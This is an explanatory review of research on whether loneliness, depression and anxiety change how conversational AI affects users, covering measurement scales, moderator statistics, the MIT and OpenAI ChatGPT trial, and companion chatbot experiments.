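# Loneliness, depression and anxiety as moderators of harm from conversational AI

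## What it means for loneliness, depression or anxiety to change a chatbot's effect

Conversational AI, commonly called a chatbot, is software that replies to people in ordinary language, in writing or aloud. People ask it questions about work and school, and many also talk to it about their feelings, relationships and health. Researchers, companies and legislators want to know how these conversations affect mental health, including whether the same chatbot affects someone who was already lonely, depressed or anxious differently from someone who was not. Such a person could benefit more or be harmed more. For example, a lonely person may gain more than a sociable one from having company at any hour, but may also lose more if the chatbot replaces friends.

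Depression and anxiety are what psychologists call internalizing conditions, in which people direct distress inward rather than act it out. Loneliness is a feeling, not a disorder, but it accompanies the other two so often that researchers tend to study all three together. Two older theories about digital media shape what they expect to find. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a compensatory use model, in which people turn to technology to cope with distress or to meet needs that their relationships leave unmet, and a theory of social displacement, in which heavy reliance on chatbots leaves fewer occasions for contact with people. The first theory explains who uses chatbots, and the second concerns the effects of that use. Neither implies that the same amount of use harms a lonely person more than anyone else,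 so researchers have to test that separately.

Chatbots fall into three broad kinds. Assistant chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose tools. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. Therapy chatbots aim to treat symptoms, and Nagata and colleagues stress that these usually have tight controls and clinical oversight, which consumer products lack. The labels describe the makers' intentions, but people confide in assistants too. Users of any of the three may develop emotional dependence, meaning they rely on the chatbot for emotional needs and feel distress when it is unavailable.

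### How researchers measure the three conditions

Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004), in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, treat loneliness as a gap between the relationships a person wants and those the person has, which is different from being alone. Only that person can report the gap, so researchers rely on questionnaires. The standard one is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 statements, such as "I feel left out", with answers from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Totals run from 20 to 80, and *Prevalence and predictors of loneliness among university students* notes that no specific cutoff marks a person as lonely. The shorter *UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8)* has eight of the statements, and its score is the average answer after researchers reverse the two positive items.

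For telephone surveys, Hughes and colleagues cut the scale to three questions, often called the UCLA-3, which ask how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each answer is scored from 1 to 3, so totals run from 3 to 9. Researchers use different cutoffs for loneliness. *Social connection and sociodemographic predictors of stroke caregivers' burden during COVID-19 pandemic* counts 6 or more as lonely. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the analysis plan for a large French trial, counts 5 or more as lonely; 5 was the median score in its pilot study.

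The long and short scales also differ in content. Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues argue in *Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales* that the 20-item scale mixes the feeling of loneliness with people's judgments of their social networks ("There are people I can turn to"), whereas the three-item scale captures the feeling more narrowly. Hughes and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.82 between the two scales (1 would be a perfect match), but Maher and colleagues point out that shared items inflate that figure. The distinction could matter a lot for chatbots, because a chatbot might ease the feeling of isolation without adding any friends, and the three-item scale would then probably show a larger change than the full scale.

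Researchers usually measure depression with the Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9. Respondents rate how often nine symptoms bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Researchers most often use 10 as the cutoff, but a score of 10 is not a diagnosis. Mental health professionals interviewed 580 of the patients in that study. Of the 103 who scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had a depressive disorder with fewer symptoms, and 33 had no depressive disorder. The PHQ-8 omits the question about thoughts of death and self-harm but gives nearly identical results. *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9*, a meta-analysis of 54 studies, reports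 a correlation of 0.996 between the two.

The GAD-7 measures general anxiety in the same way. It covers seven symptoms, with the same four answers and a total from 0 to 21. In *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) suggested cutoffs of 5, 10 and 15 for mild, moderate and severe anxiety. Researchers measure fear of meeting and talking to people separately, with the Social Interaction Anxiety Scale (SIAS). Its scores go up to 80, and 34 and 43 are common cutoffs.

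These conditions overlap, though not completely. Spitzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8, yet 99 of the 169 patients with severe anxiety scores did not have severe depression scores. Hughes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between the three-item loneliness scale and depressive symptoms. So if a trial finds that lonely users fare worse, the reason may be depression, and researchers cannot separate the two if their analysis includes only loneliness.

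### Moderators, predictors and mediators

Suppose an experimenter measures loneliness in a large sample, then randomly assigns half to use a chatbot daily for a month and half to carry on as before. Chatbot use raises loneliness by 0.20 standard deviations (SD) among people who were in the lonelier half at the start and by 0.05 SD among the rest. The SD is the typical spread of scores, and it allows effects on different scales to be compared. Hughes and colleagues found an SD of 1.34 points on the three-item loneliness scale among older Americans, so 0.20 SD is about a quarter of a point, equivalent to one user in four moving up one step on one question.

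The average effect in this example is 0.125 SD. The difference between the two effects, 0.15 SD, is called the interaction. It makes loneliness a moderator, which is a characteristic that changes the size or direction of a treatment's effect. In a second imaginary trial, the chatbot adds 0.125 SD of loneliness for everybody, and the lonelier half ends up lonelier than the other half by the same margin with or without it. Loneliness is then only a predictor, a characteristic that goes with worse outcomes whether or not the person gets the treatment. The table shows average loneliness at the end of both trials, in SD, with the less lonely half without a chatbot set to zero.

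| Case | Group | No chatbot | Chatbot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Less lonely half | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Moderator | Lonelier half | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Predictor only | Less lonely half | 0.00 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Predictor only | Lonelier half | 1.00 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

In both cases, the people who end up loneliest are the lonely people with a chatbot. A researcher who looked only at chatbot users would see a gap between the halves of 1.15 SD in one case and 1.00 SD in the other, but could not tell how much of either gap the chatbot caused. To work that out, the researcher would also need the column for people without a chatbot.

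In *Messages for Clinicians*, a review of how clinical trials handle such characteristics, Kraemer (2016) argues that a plain predictor doesn't help in choosing between a treatment and its alternative, because the same choice is better for everyone. A moderator can justify different choices for different people, but an average effect can conceal this difference. If chatbot use raised loneliness by 0.15 SD in one half of a sample and lowered it by 0.15 SD in the other, the average effect would be zero and the chatbot would look harmless. Predictors can still be relevant to harm, because a uniform effect of 0.125 SD may matter more to people who are already close to a clinical threshold, even though the effect is no bigger for them.

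A mediator, by contrast, is a step through which a treatment produces its effect. Kraemer, Wilson and colleagues write in *Mediators and moderators of treatment effects in randomized clinical trials* that moderators identify on whom and under what circumstances treatments have different effects, while mediators identify why and how. Candidate mediators include displacement, in which chatbot use replaces contact with people, and rumination, which Fréget and colleagues list as a way daily conversations about personal problems could make people feel worse. Loneliness can play either role, depending on timing. Loneliness before the trial can moderate the chatbot's effect, while loneliness in the second week, if the chatbot changed it, could mediate its effect on depression in the fourth.

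Researchers usually estimate a moderator's influence with a regression equation:

Y = a + bT + cM + d(T × M)

In the example, Y is a person's expected loneliness at the end. T is 1 for people in the chatbot arm and 0 for the others, and M is 1 for the lonelier half and 0 for the less lonely half. The four coefficients then match the upper half of the table:

- a is the average for the less lonely half without a chatbot, 0.00.
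- b is the chatbot's effect in the less lonely half, 0.05.
- c is the gap between the halves when nobody has a chatbot, 1.00.
- d is the interaction term, 0.15, the extra effect in the lonelier half.

The effect in the lonelier half is b + d, or 0.20. In the predictor-only case, b is 0.125, c is still 1.00 and d is zero. *Determining How Effective a Treatment Will Be for an Individual Patient* (Kraemer, 2012) adds the case in which c and d are both zero and the characteristic is irrelevant.

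With the 0/1 coding above, b is the effect in one group only, though it is easy to misread as the average effect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) codes both variables as −0.5 and +0.5, which makes b the average effect of 0.125 and leaves d at 0.15. Many studies use the full loneliness score, measured in SDs from the mean, rather than splitting people into two groups. The interaction term then measures how much the effect changes with each SD of loneliness.

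### The dose people get and the dose they choose

Random assignment decides which arm a person joins, but not how much they then talk to the chatbot. Randomization therefore protects only the assigned dose (the amount or kind of use the experimenter sets), not the chosen dose (the amount participants pick for themselves).

Suppose everyone in the chatbot arm is told to chat for at least five minutes a day. One participant goes through a breakup in the second week, talks to the chatbot for an hour every night, and reports more loneliness at the end. Another is busy with friends and does the minimum. With enough participants like these, minutes of use will correlate with loneliness across the arm even if the chatbot has no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start does not remove this bias, because the breakup came later. The bias can also run the other way if people who enjoy the conversations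 continue and disappointed people stop. Kraemer's review makes the general point that randomization guarantees independence from the treatment only for characteristics that precede it. To learn whether more use causes more loneliness, an experimenter would have to randomly assign different amounts of use, such as 5, 20 and 60 minutes a day, and compare the groups as assigned.

Surveys have a similar problem, called a selection effect, which is a difference between users and non-users that existed before the use began. Within a trial, the safe comparison is the intention-to-treat effect, the difference in outcomes between the groups as randomized, whether or not people complied. Fréget and colleagues use this as their main estimate. They ask half of their participants to have at least one brief personal conversation with a chatbot each day for 28 days, and record how many days people did so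 as a separate outcome.

Intention-to-treat effects can differ between lonely participants and others simply because the two groups comply at different rates. Suppose that using a chatbot as instructed raises loneliness by 0.20 SD in anyone who does so, lonely or not, and that no one else changes. If 90% of lonely participants comply and 50% of the others do, the intention-to-treat effects are 0.18 and 0.10 SD. The interaction of 0.08 SD is real and might matter to a company deciding whether to promote a chatbot, but it isn't evidence that lonely people are more sensitive to the conversations.

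Regression to the mean is a problem even when everyone complies. Because moods change and answers contain some error, people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time. *Developing a measure of loneliness* (1978), which introduced the original UCLA scale, reports a correlation of 0.73 between scores two months apart. If the average and the spread stay the same, a group that starts 1.5 SD above the mean should average about 1.1 SD above it two months later (1.5 × 0.73). That is a fall of about 0.4 SD without any treatment, twice the larger effect in the example.

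A study that gave chatbots to lonely volunteers and had no control group would therefore tend to find an improvement. If it also included people with low loneliness scores, their scores would tend to rise for the same reason. Loneliness would then look like a moderator, because the chatbot would seem to help lonely people and harm everyone else. A randomized control arm corrects for this because the drift is the same, on average, for equally lonely people in both arms.

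### How many participants it takes to find a moderator

Even a well-run trial can miss a moderator if it has too few participants. Gelman's derivation starts from the standard error, the typical distance between a trial's estimate and the truth. If a trial has two arms of N/2 people each and an outcome with an SD of 1, the standard error of the difference between the arms is √(2/N + 2/N), or 2/√N. The interaction is the difference between two such differences, measured across four groups of N/4 people. Its standard error is √(4/N + 4/N + 4/N + 4/N), or 4/√N, which is twice as large.

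Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, so the smallest detectable average effect is 5.6/√N and the smallest detectable interaction is 11.2/√N.

| Participants | Average effect (SD) | Interaction (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 981 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
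| 183 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Fréget and colleagues plan to have 8,000 people at the end of their trial, enough to detect an average effect of 0.06 SD, but they don't give a corresponding figure for interactions. Detecting the interaction of 0.15 SD in the example above takes about 5,600 participants. The four-week ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI had 981. A trial of that size would have roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting the interaction, and a trial of 183 would have less than a one-in-ten chance.

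Adjusting for participants' starting scores lets a trial detect smaller effects. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.73, the smallest detectable effect shrinks by about a third, so for an interaction with 981 participants it drops from 0.36 to roughly 0.24 SD. Using the full loneliness score also keeps more information than splitting participants into halves. Unequal groups make an interaction harder to detect. In *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009), a telephone survey of 198,678 American adults, 8.6% scored 10 or more. If one participant in ten is above such a cutoff, the standard error of the interaction rises to about 6.7/√N, and a trial of 981 could reliably detect only a difference of 0.60 SD or more. Trials that recruit from the general public are therefore least able to detect different effects in people with high scores, whom many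 would most like to protect.

Small trials also overestimate the effects they detect. Gelman gives the example of an interaction half the size of the average effect, in a trial with 80% power to detect the average effect. That trial has only 10% power to detect the interaction, and the estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large. Testing many combinations makes this worse. Three conditions and four outcomes make twelve tests, which would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive if they were independent. Naming the moderators in advance, as Fréget and colleagues do, at least lets readers count the tests.

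Researchers often take the shortcut of testing the effect in each group separately and reporting a moderator when one result is significant and the other is not. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this among the reasons so many small studies appear to find interactions, and Kraemer's review also criticizes it. With 981 participants and the effects from the example, the effect would be 0.20 SD in the lonelier half, which is significant, and 0.05 SD in the other half, which is not, each with a standard error of 0.09. The difference between the halves is 0.15 SD with a standard error of 0.13, so chance alone could easily produce it.

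Lonely users may respond differently from others even when a trial finds no significant interaction. Most trials of chatbots and well-being have far fewer than 8,000 participants and could miss a real moderator. If a trial of 981 people estimated the interaction at zero, its 95% confidence interval would still run from about −0.25 to +0.25 SD. That range would include the possibility that the chatbot harms lonely people four times as much as everyone else.

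## The four-week ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI

In March 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week randomized trial together with a study of how people use ChatGPT in ordinary life. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation, and neither had a clear effect on loneliness. Participants who chose to talk longer tended to be lonelier, and several news outlets treated this link as evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

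### Three chatbots and three kinds of conversation

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The participants were 40 years old on average, and about half were women. Nearly half already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, but 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. Their loneliness at the start averaged 2.22 (SD 0.77) on the eight-item UCLA scale, which runs from 1 to 4.

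All participants used GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in one of three versions. One group typed to the ordinary chatbot, a second spoke to a "neutral" voice with a professional manner, and a third spoke to an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive. The researchers created the two voices with different background instructions, which changed the chatbot's words as well as its tone, so the voice and text groups differed in more than whether people spoke or typed.

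They paired each of these three chatbots with three kinds of conversation, which made nine conditions of about 109 people each. Some participants could talk about anything. Others received a daily personal prompt, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life", meant to resemble the use of a companion chatbot. The rest received non-personal prompts, for example on how historical events shaped modern technology, meant to resemble the use of an assistant. Participants and chatbots exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

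The trial's four outcomes were loneliness, socializing with family and friends (from 0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences. Depression and anxiety were not outcomes. Because people cannot depend on a chatbot they have not yet used, the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of conversations. The starting scores for these two outcomes therefore already include any effect that appeared during that week.

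### What the assigned conditions changed

The researchers revised their paper in October 2025, and some main findings changed. The first version reported that people who used a voice chatbot ended up less lonely than people who typed, and that personal conversation made people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation. In the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, neither the form of the chatbot nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness or socializing.

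The table gives the regression coefficients for the assigned conditions. A negative coefficient means a lower score than in the comparison group. The voice chatbots are compared with the text chatbot, and the personal prompts with open-ended conversation.

| Comparison | First version, March 2025 | Revised version, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, loneliness | −0.04 (p = 0.005) | No significant effect |
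| Engaging voice, loneliness | −0.03 (p = 0.02) | No significant effect |
| Engaging voice, socializing | 0.03 (p = 0.09) | No significant effect |
| Neutral voice, dependence | −0.07 (p = 0.0002) | No significant effect |
| Engaging voice, dependence | −0.11 (p < 0.0001) | No significant effect |
| Personal topics, loneliness | 0.03 (p = 0.02) | No significant effect |
| Personal topics, dependence | −0.06 (p = 0.004) | −0.09 (p = 0.05) |
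| Personal topics, problematic use | −0.03 (p = 0.0007) | −0.04 (p = 0.04) |

Even the March effects on loneliness were small, at less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. They also depended on holding daily use constant when comparing the conditions, which is a questionable adjustment. The main model in the revised version adjusts only for starting score, age and gender.

The assigned chatbot affected how long people talked, so holding daily use constant can bias the comparison between chatbots. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who spoke to the engaging voice for six minutes a day was therefore typical of that group, while someone who typed for six minutes was keener than most of the text group and perhaps had more reason to want to talk. If keener users tend to be lonelier, comparing the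 groups at equal minutes will make the voice look beneficial even when it has no effect.

The same bias would make personal conversation look harmful. People with personal prompts talked for 5.12 minutes a day, against 6.02 for people who could choose their topic, so among people who talked for the same time, those with personal prompts were keener to use ChatGPT. Both of the March findings on loneliness are in the direction this bias would produce, and both disappeared when the researchers dropped daily use from the model. This doesn't prove that adjusting for daily use created the findings, but it is a likely explanation.

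The lower dependence after personal conversation is harder to dismiss, because the bias would have pushed the result the other way, but it is still weak evidence. Comparing two voice chatbots and two kinds of prompt on four outcomes each makes 16 tests, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions. If the result is real, it goes against the intuition that confiding in a chatbot makes people attached to it, though being given a set topic every day may make the conversations feel more like an exercise than a friendship.

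### The minutes that participants chose

In the first version, longer daily use was associated with more loneliness (a coefficient of 0.03), less socializing (−0.05), more emotional dependence (0.10) and more problematic use (0.04), after adjusting for each person's starting score. All p-values were below 0.0001. The revised abstract also reports consistently worse outcomes among people who voluntarily used the chatbot more, whichever condition they were in.

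Participants spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the instructions required, and the text group averaged less than the five-minute minimum. Individual averages ranged from about one minute a day to just under 28, so even the most active participant's use was modest. Most people were near the low end, so the association with heavier use depends a good deal on a small number who talked much longer than they had to. It is weak evidence about people who spend hours a day with a chatbot.

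The trial assigned every participant the same five minutes of use, so the differences in use were the participants' own choice. Adjusting for the starting score does not remove the resulting bias, because events during the trial can change both mood and use, and eight questions measure initial loneliness imperfectly.

People who feel they need a chatbot will naturally spend more time with it, so long use may be a symptom of dependence as much as a cause. Problematic use overlaps even more with time spent, because its questionnaire includes questions about excessive use. The associations with loneliness and socializing are more informative, because neither of those questionnaires includes questions about chatbots.

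The first version also tested whether the association with daily use differed between conditions. Extra minutes with the neutral voice were associated with a steeper drop in socializing than extra minutes of text (−0.05) and a larger rise in problematic use (0.03). Extra minutes of non-personal conversation were associated with more dependence than extra minutes of open-ended talk (0.05), but with a smaller drop in socializing (also 0.05). The claim that voice helps in small amounts and harms in large ones came from these results. Although these numbers are interaction terms, daily use is not a moderator in the proper sense, because people chose their minutes after the researchers had assigned the chatbot, and partly in response to it. A company therefore could not use them to predict which customers should avoid voice.

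### Loneliness, attachment and trust as predictors

Loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end, far better than daily use did. Its coefficient was 0.88, which means that, other things being equal, a gap between two people's starting scores would shrink to about 88% of its size by the fourth week. This slight narrowing doesn't show that ChatGPT helped the lonelier participants, because regression to the mean would produce it anyway. The coefficient is also not evidence that initial loneliness moderated the effect of using ChatGPT.

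In the paper's first version, people with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached to others ended up lonelier, and people who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. The revised abstract does not mention attachment, but links trust and social attraction to the chatbot (roughly, seeing it as a possible friend) with both dependence and problematic use. Trust and attraction are opinions about the chatbot that the conversations could have shaped, so they may have grown along with dependence instead of preceding it. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint statement with the MIT Media Lab, acknowledges that the trial's design cannot establish causation for these personal factors.

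Fang and colleagues also recorded earlier use of companion chatbots. About 280 participants had some experience with them, or roughly 31 in each of the nine conditions. Comparing these participants with the other 700 could show whether earlier use predicts higher scores at the end of the trial, but not whether ChatGPT affects earlier users differently, because all 981 participants used it.

The trial could have detected a narrower kind of moderator. Because the researchers randomly assigned text and voice, they could test whether the difference between the two was larger for people who started out lonely. The first version of the paper includes exploratory interactions between starting scores and conditions, but the revised abstract presents individual characteristics only as associations. With about 327 people per chatbot, the trial could easily have missed a moderator of moderate size,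 so lonely people may still do better with one form of chatbot than another.

### What the missing no-chatbot group rules out

Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, each with a coefficient of −0.02. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. Even the text and open-ended conversation groups, which they label controls, used ChatGPT every day.

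The trial's null results compare one way of using ChatGPT with another, so they cannot show that ChatGPT was harmless. Nor can the trial show that ChatGPT reduced loneliness, even though participants were less lonely at the end. If a few minutes a day with any chatbot made people 0.1 SD lonelier, whatever they talked about, the effect would have produced no difference between the nine conditions. A simultaneous improvement for some other reason, such as the end of winter, could then have hidden the harm completely.

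Because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, the researchers also could not test whether lonely people respond differently to having one. They could only compare lonely users with less lonely ones.

### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT itself

People who talk to a chatbot because researchers asked them to may not use it as they ordinarily would. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, therefore analyzed more than three million real conversations for "affective cues", their term for signs of emotional engagement such as affection or a request for support.

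A language model classified the conversations, and no person read them. The model first checked whether a conversation suggested loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or possible dependence. If it did, the model checked for more specific features, such as whether the user sought support or the chatbot used a pet name. The researchers ran about 36 million classifications. This method can describe patterns across many users, but classifying a conversation as lonely is not the same as measuring the user's loneliness with a questionnaire.

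They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. They defined heavy users as people who had been among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day, and compared them with a random sample of other people who used the feature. The vast majority of conversations contained no affective cues. Cues were more common among heavy users, but only a small group of them had cues in a large share of their conversations. According to OpenAI, people in this group were significantly more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend.

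The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users in November 2024, of whom 1,743 were heavy users and 2,333 came from the random sample. The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to feel distress if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority in either group saw ChatGPT as a friend or preferred it to talking face to face. The survey reached people through a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, but the voice feature was at first available only on phones, so some of the heaviest voice users probably never saw the survey. Users who did see it could ignore it.

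Because of this concentration, a study's average can hide harm to a small group. If emotional use made 2% of users lonelier by 0.5 SD and left everyone else unaffected, the average effect would be 0.01 SD, far too small for even a trial of 8,000 people to detect. A trial of 981 would contain about 20 such users. Phang and colleagues conclude that researchers should study specific groups of users as well as the whole platform.

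The platform study doesn't show whether the people in the small group were lonely or depressed. The researchers identified them by how they talked to ChatGPT, and the survey asked mainly whether people saw it as a tool or a companion.

The two studies also differ on voice. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations on the platform, most affective cues were between 3 and 10 times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, text users showed more cues per message. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but self-selection probably explains part of the reversal. People on the platform choose whether to use voice, and those who want an intimate conversation may be more inclined to speak than to type.

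### From a correlation to a headline

The first version's abstract stated that higher daily use "correlated with" loneliness, dependence, problematic use and less socializing. Fortune's headline, which appears on the MIT Media Lab's page *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, presented ChatGPT as the cause, although the article quoted the abstract correctly. *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier*, another article on the MIT Media Lab's site, said it was unclear whether the chatbot caused the loneliness or lonely people sought it out. Tom's Guide's *Is ChatGPT making us lonely?* said that more use "can lead to" loneliness. It also reported that voice reduced dependence most when the tone was neutral, whereas the first version had found the larger reduction with the engaging voice.

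Gizmodo went further, saying in its headline that lonely people were even sadder after using chatbots. According to the article, people who were lonely before the study felt worse after it. The coefficient of 0.88 does not support that claim, because it means that participants who started out lonelier than others remained so by a slightly smaller margin. The article also claimed that lonely users tended to fare worse with voice than with text, but the sentence it cited from the abstract was about people with high daily use. Heavy users and lonely users are different groups, though they may overlap. The article treated them as the same group and so presented an association with how much participants chose to use the chatbot as a finding about vulnerable people.

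In a Bloomberg article, reproduced on the MIT Media Lab's page *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang said the researchers were wary of people concluding that more use would necessarily have negative consequences. Fang noted that the trial had not controlled the amount of use as a main factor and had no comparison group without chatbots. In their joint statement, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab called the links with personal traits and extended use "not causal" and advised against generalizing the results.

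The researchers' own wording was less careful in places. The first version had a section heading stating that daily chatbot use "impacts loneliness and socialization with real people", and the joint statement said that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. A journalist who took these phrases at face value would have understood the findings much as the headlines presented them.

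## Companion chatbots compared with word games, a diary and a human stranger

The ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI had no group without a chatbot. Three other research projects did, and much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from what the people without a chatbot were doing and how soon the researchers asked about loneliness. In one, people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with a companion chatbot. In another, three weeks with a companion chatbot had no clearer effect on loneliness than three weeks of word games. In the third, a chatbot helped new university students no more than writing one sentence a day in a diary, while texting another student did help.

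### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, report four experiments with chatbots they built on OpenAI's models. In the first, people recruited online spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, using YouTube, or doing nothing, with no phone, person or pet. Before and after, they answered the UCLA-3 loneliness questions about how they felt at that moment, on a 100-point scale. The chatbot lowered loneliness by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 10.3), or 0.25 SD.

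The table compares that fall with the change in each of the other groups. The intervals follow from the paper's means and test statistics.

| Comparison activity | Change in loneliness | Chatbot's advantage (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | +4.9 | 11.7 (6.8 to 16.5) |
| YouTube | −3.1 | 3.7 (−1.0 to 8.4) |
| Talking to a stranger | −7.1 | −0.4 (−7.0 to 6.3) |

The chatbot clearly beat doing nothing, but more than a third of that advantage came from people getting lonelier when they sat alone for 15 minutes. Its advantage over YouTube may have been zero, although the abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), states that chatbots reduced loneliness more. In the working paper, the fall in loneliness within each group was significant for the chatbot but not for YouTube, though YouTube came close (p = 0.064). The evidence that a chatbot works as well as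 a person is also imprecise, because the interval includes differences in either direction about as large as the whole effect.

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence. In it, 1,381 people talked to GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to act as a caring companion, a formal assistant, or a limited tool that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and rose by 0.5 with the limited tool. The companion's advantage was 9.2 points over the limited tool (6.8 to 11.6), or 0.50 SD, and 6.6 points over the assistant (4.4 to 8.9), or 0.38 SD. Participants felt far more "heard" by the companion, and in a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for much of the difference.

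Asking people about loneliness before a friendly chat may prompt them to report an improvement afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they asked only at the end, and the companion group was still 11.3 points less lonely than the limited-tool group (7.2 to 15.4), or 0.40 SD. They add in the journal version that neither distraction nor talking about oneself explains the benefit on its own. It is thus well established that a caring chatbot can briefly relieve loneliness, at least among American adults who take paid online studies.

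### A week of daily sessions

In the remaining experiment, 314 people used a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported their loneliness once a day. The chatbot users' average loneliness fell from 36.6 points before a session to 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 SD. After their sessions, they were about 5.5 points (1.1 to 9.9) less lonely than the comparison group, though the difference was significant on only four of the seven days.

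That compares people who had just finished a friendly conversation with people who had not. A lasting benefit should also show up before the next session, but there is little sign of one. Chatbot users averaged 36.6 points before their sessions, and the comparison group averaged 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5, so chatbot users seem to have been about as lonely as people without a chatbot. Loneliness fell in both groups over the week, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins themselves may have felt supportive. They wrote in the working paper's abstract that the companion consistently reduced loneliness over the week, but in the journal version they call the reductions "momentary", which fits the data better.

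The chatbot sessions also required more effort, taking about 20 minutes each, while the comparison survey took less than two. In the chatbot group, 23% of participants dropped out, compared with 14% of the others, but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts. Participants who sent more messages had slightly larger falls in loneliness, the reverse of the association in the ChatGPT trial, but in both studies participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

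### Whether lonelier people gained more

Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's report on a seminar by De Freitas, states that lonelier people benefited more. Similarly, according to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, people who were lonelier beforehand felt relief. Neither source includes a number, and the main text of the 2024 working paper contains no test of the claim.

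Loneliness scores would easily show a larger fall among lonelier people even if everyone responded in the same way, because someone who starts at 3 points on a 100-point scale cannot fall by 7. Regression to the mean would add to the difference. The experiment with 1,381 people could be used to test moderation properly, since the group with the limited tool answered the same questions before and after.

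Lonely people seem to seek out companion chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of App Store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of reviews of ChatGPT. On Cleverbot, an older chatbot, conversations that mentioned loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, about twice as long as others. Neither figure measures how much relief users get.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

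In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika or playing New York Times word games, such as Wordle. The games were a more demanding comparison than doing nothing, because both activities involve typing alone on a device and earning small rewards. A difference between the groups would therefore have pointed to the companionship itself. Participants did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week, and 155 completed the study.

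The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (measured with a questionnaire about relationships, belonging and daily life), or how much they thought the activity had affected their social lives. With 155 people, the 95% confidence interval around a difference would extend about 0.31 SD in each direction. A large benefit or harm is therefore unlikely, but the trial would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 SD, roughly the difference that De Freitas and colleagues found between people who had just used a chatbot and people who hadn't.

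The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and on day 14, but not on day 21. This might mean that Replika revived people's interest in others, or that it left them wanting something it could not provide, but the questions do not distinguish between these explanations.

Two of Guingrich and Graziano's seven preregistered hypotheses concerned vulnerable people, and the data supported neither. They expected people who were lonelier at the start to attribute more human qualities, such as feelings and consciousness, to the chatbot. The correlation was 0.03, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.25. They also expected vulnerable people to report a greater impact on their social lives. They divided the 78 chatbot users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based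 on loneliness, mental health conditions, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The two groups reported similar impacts (p = 0.40).

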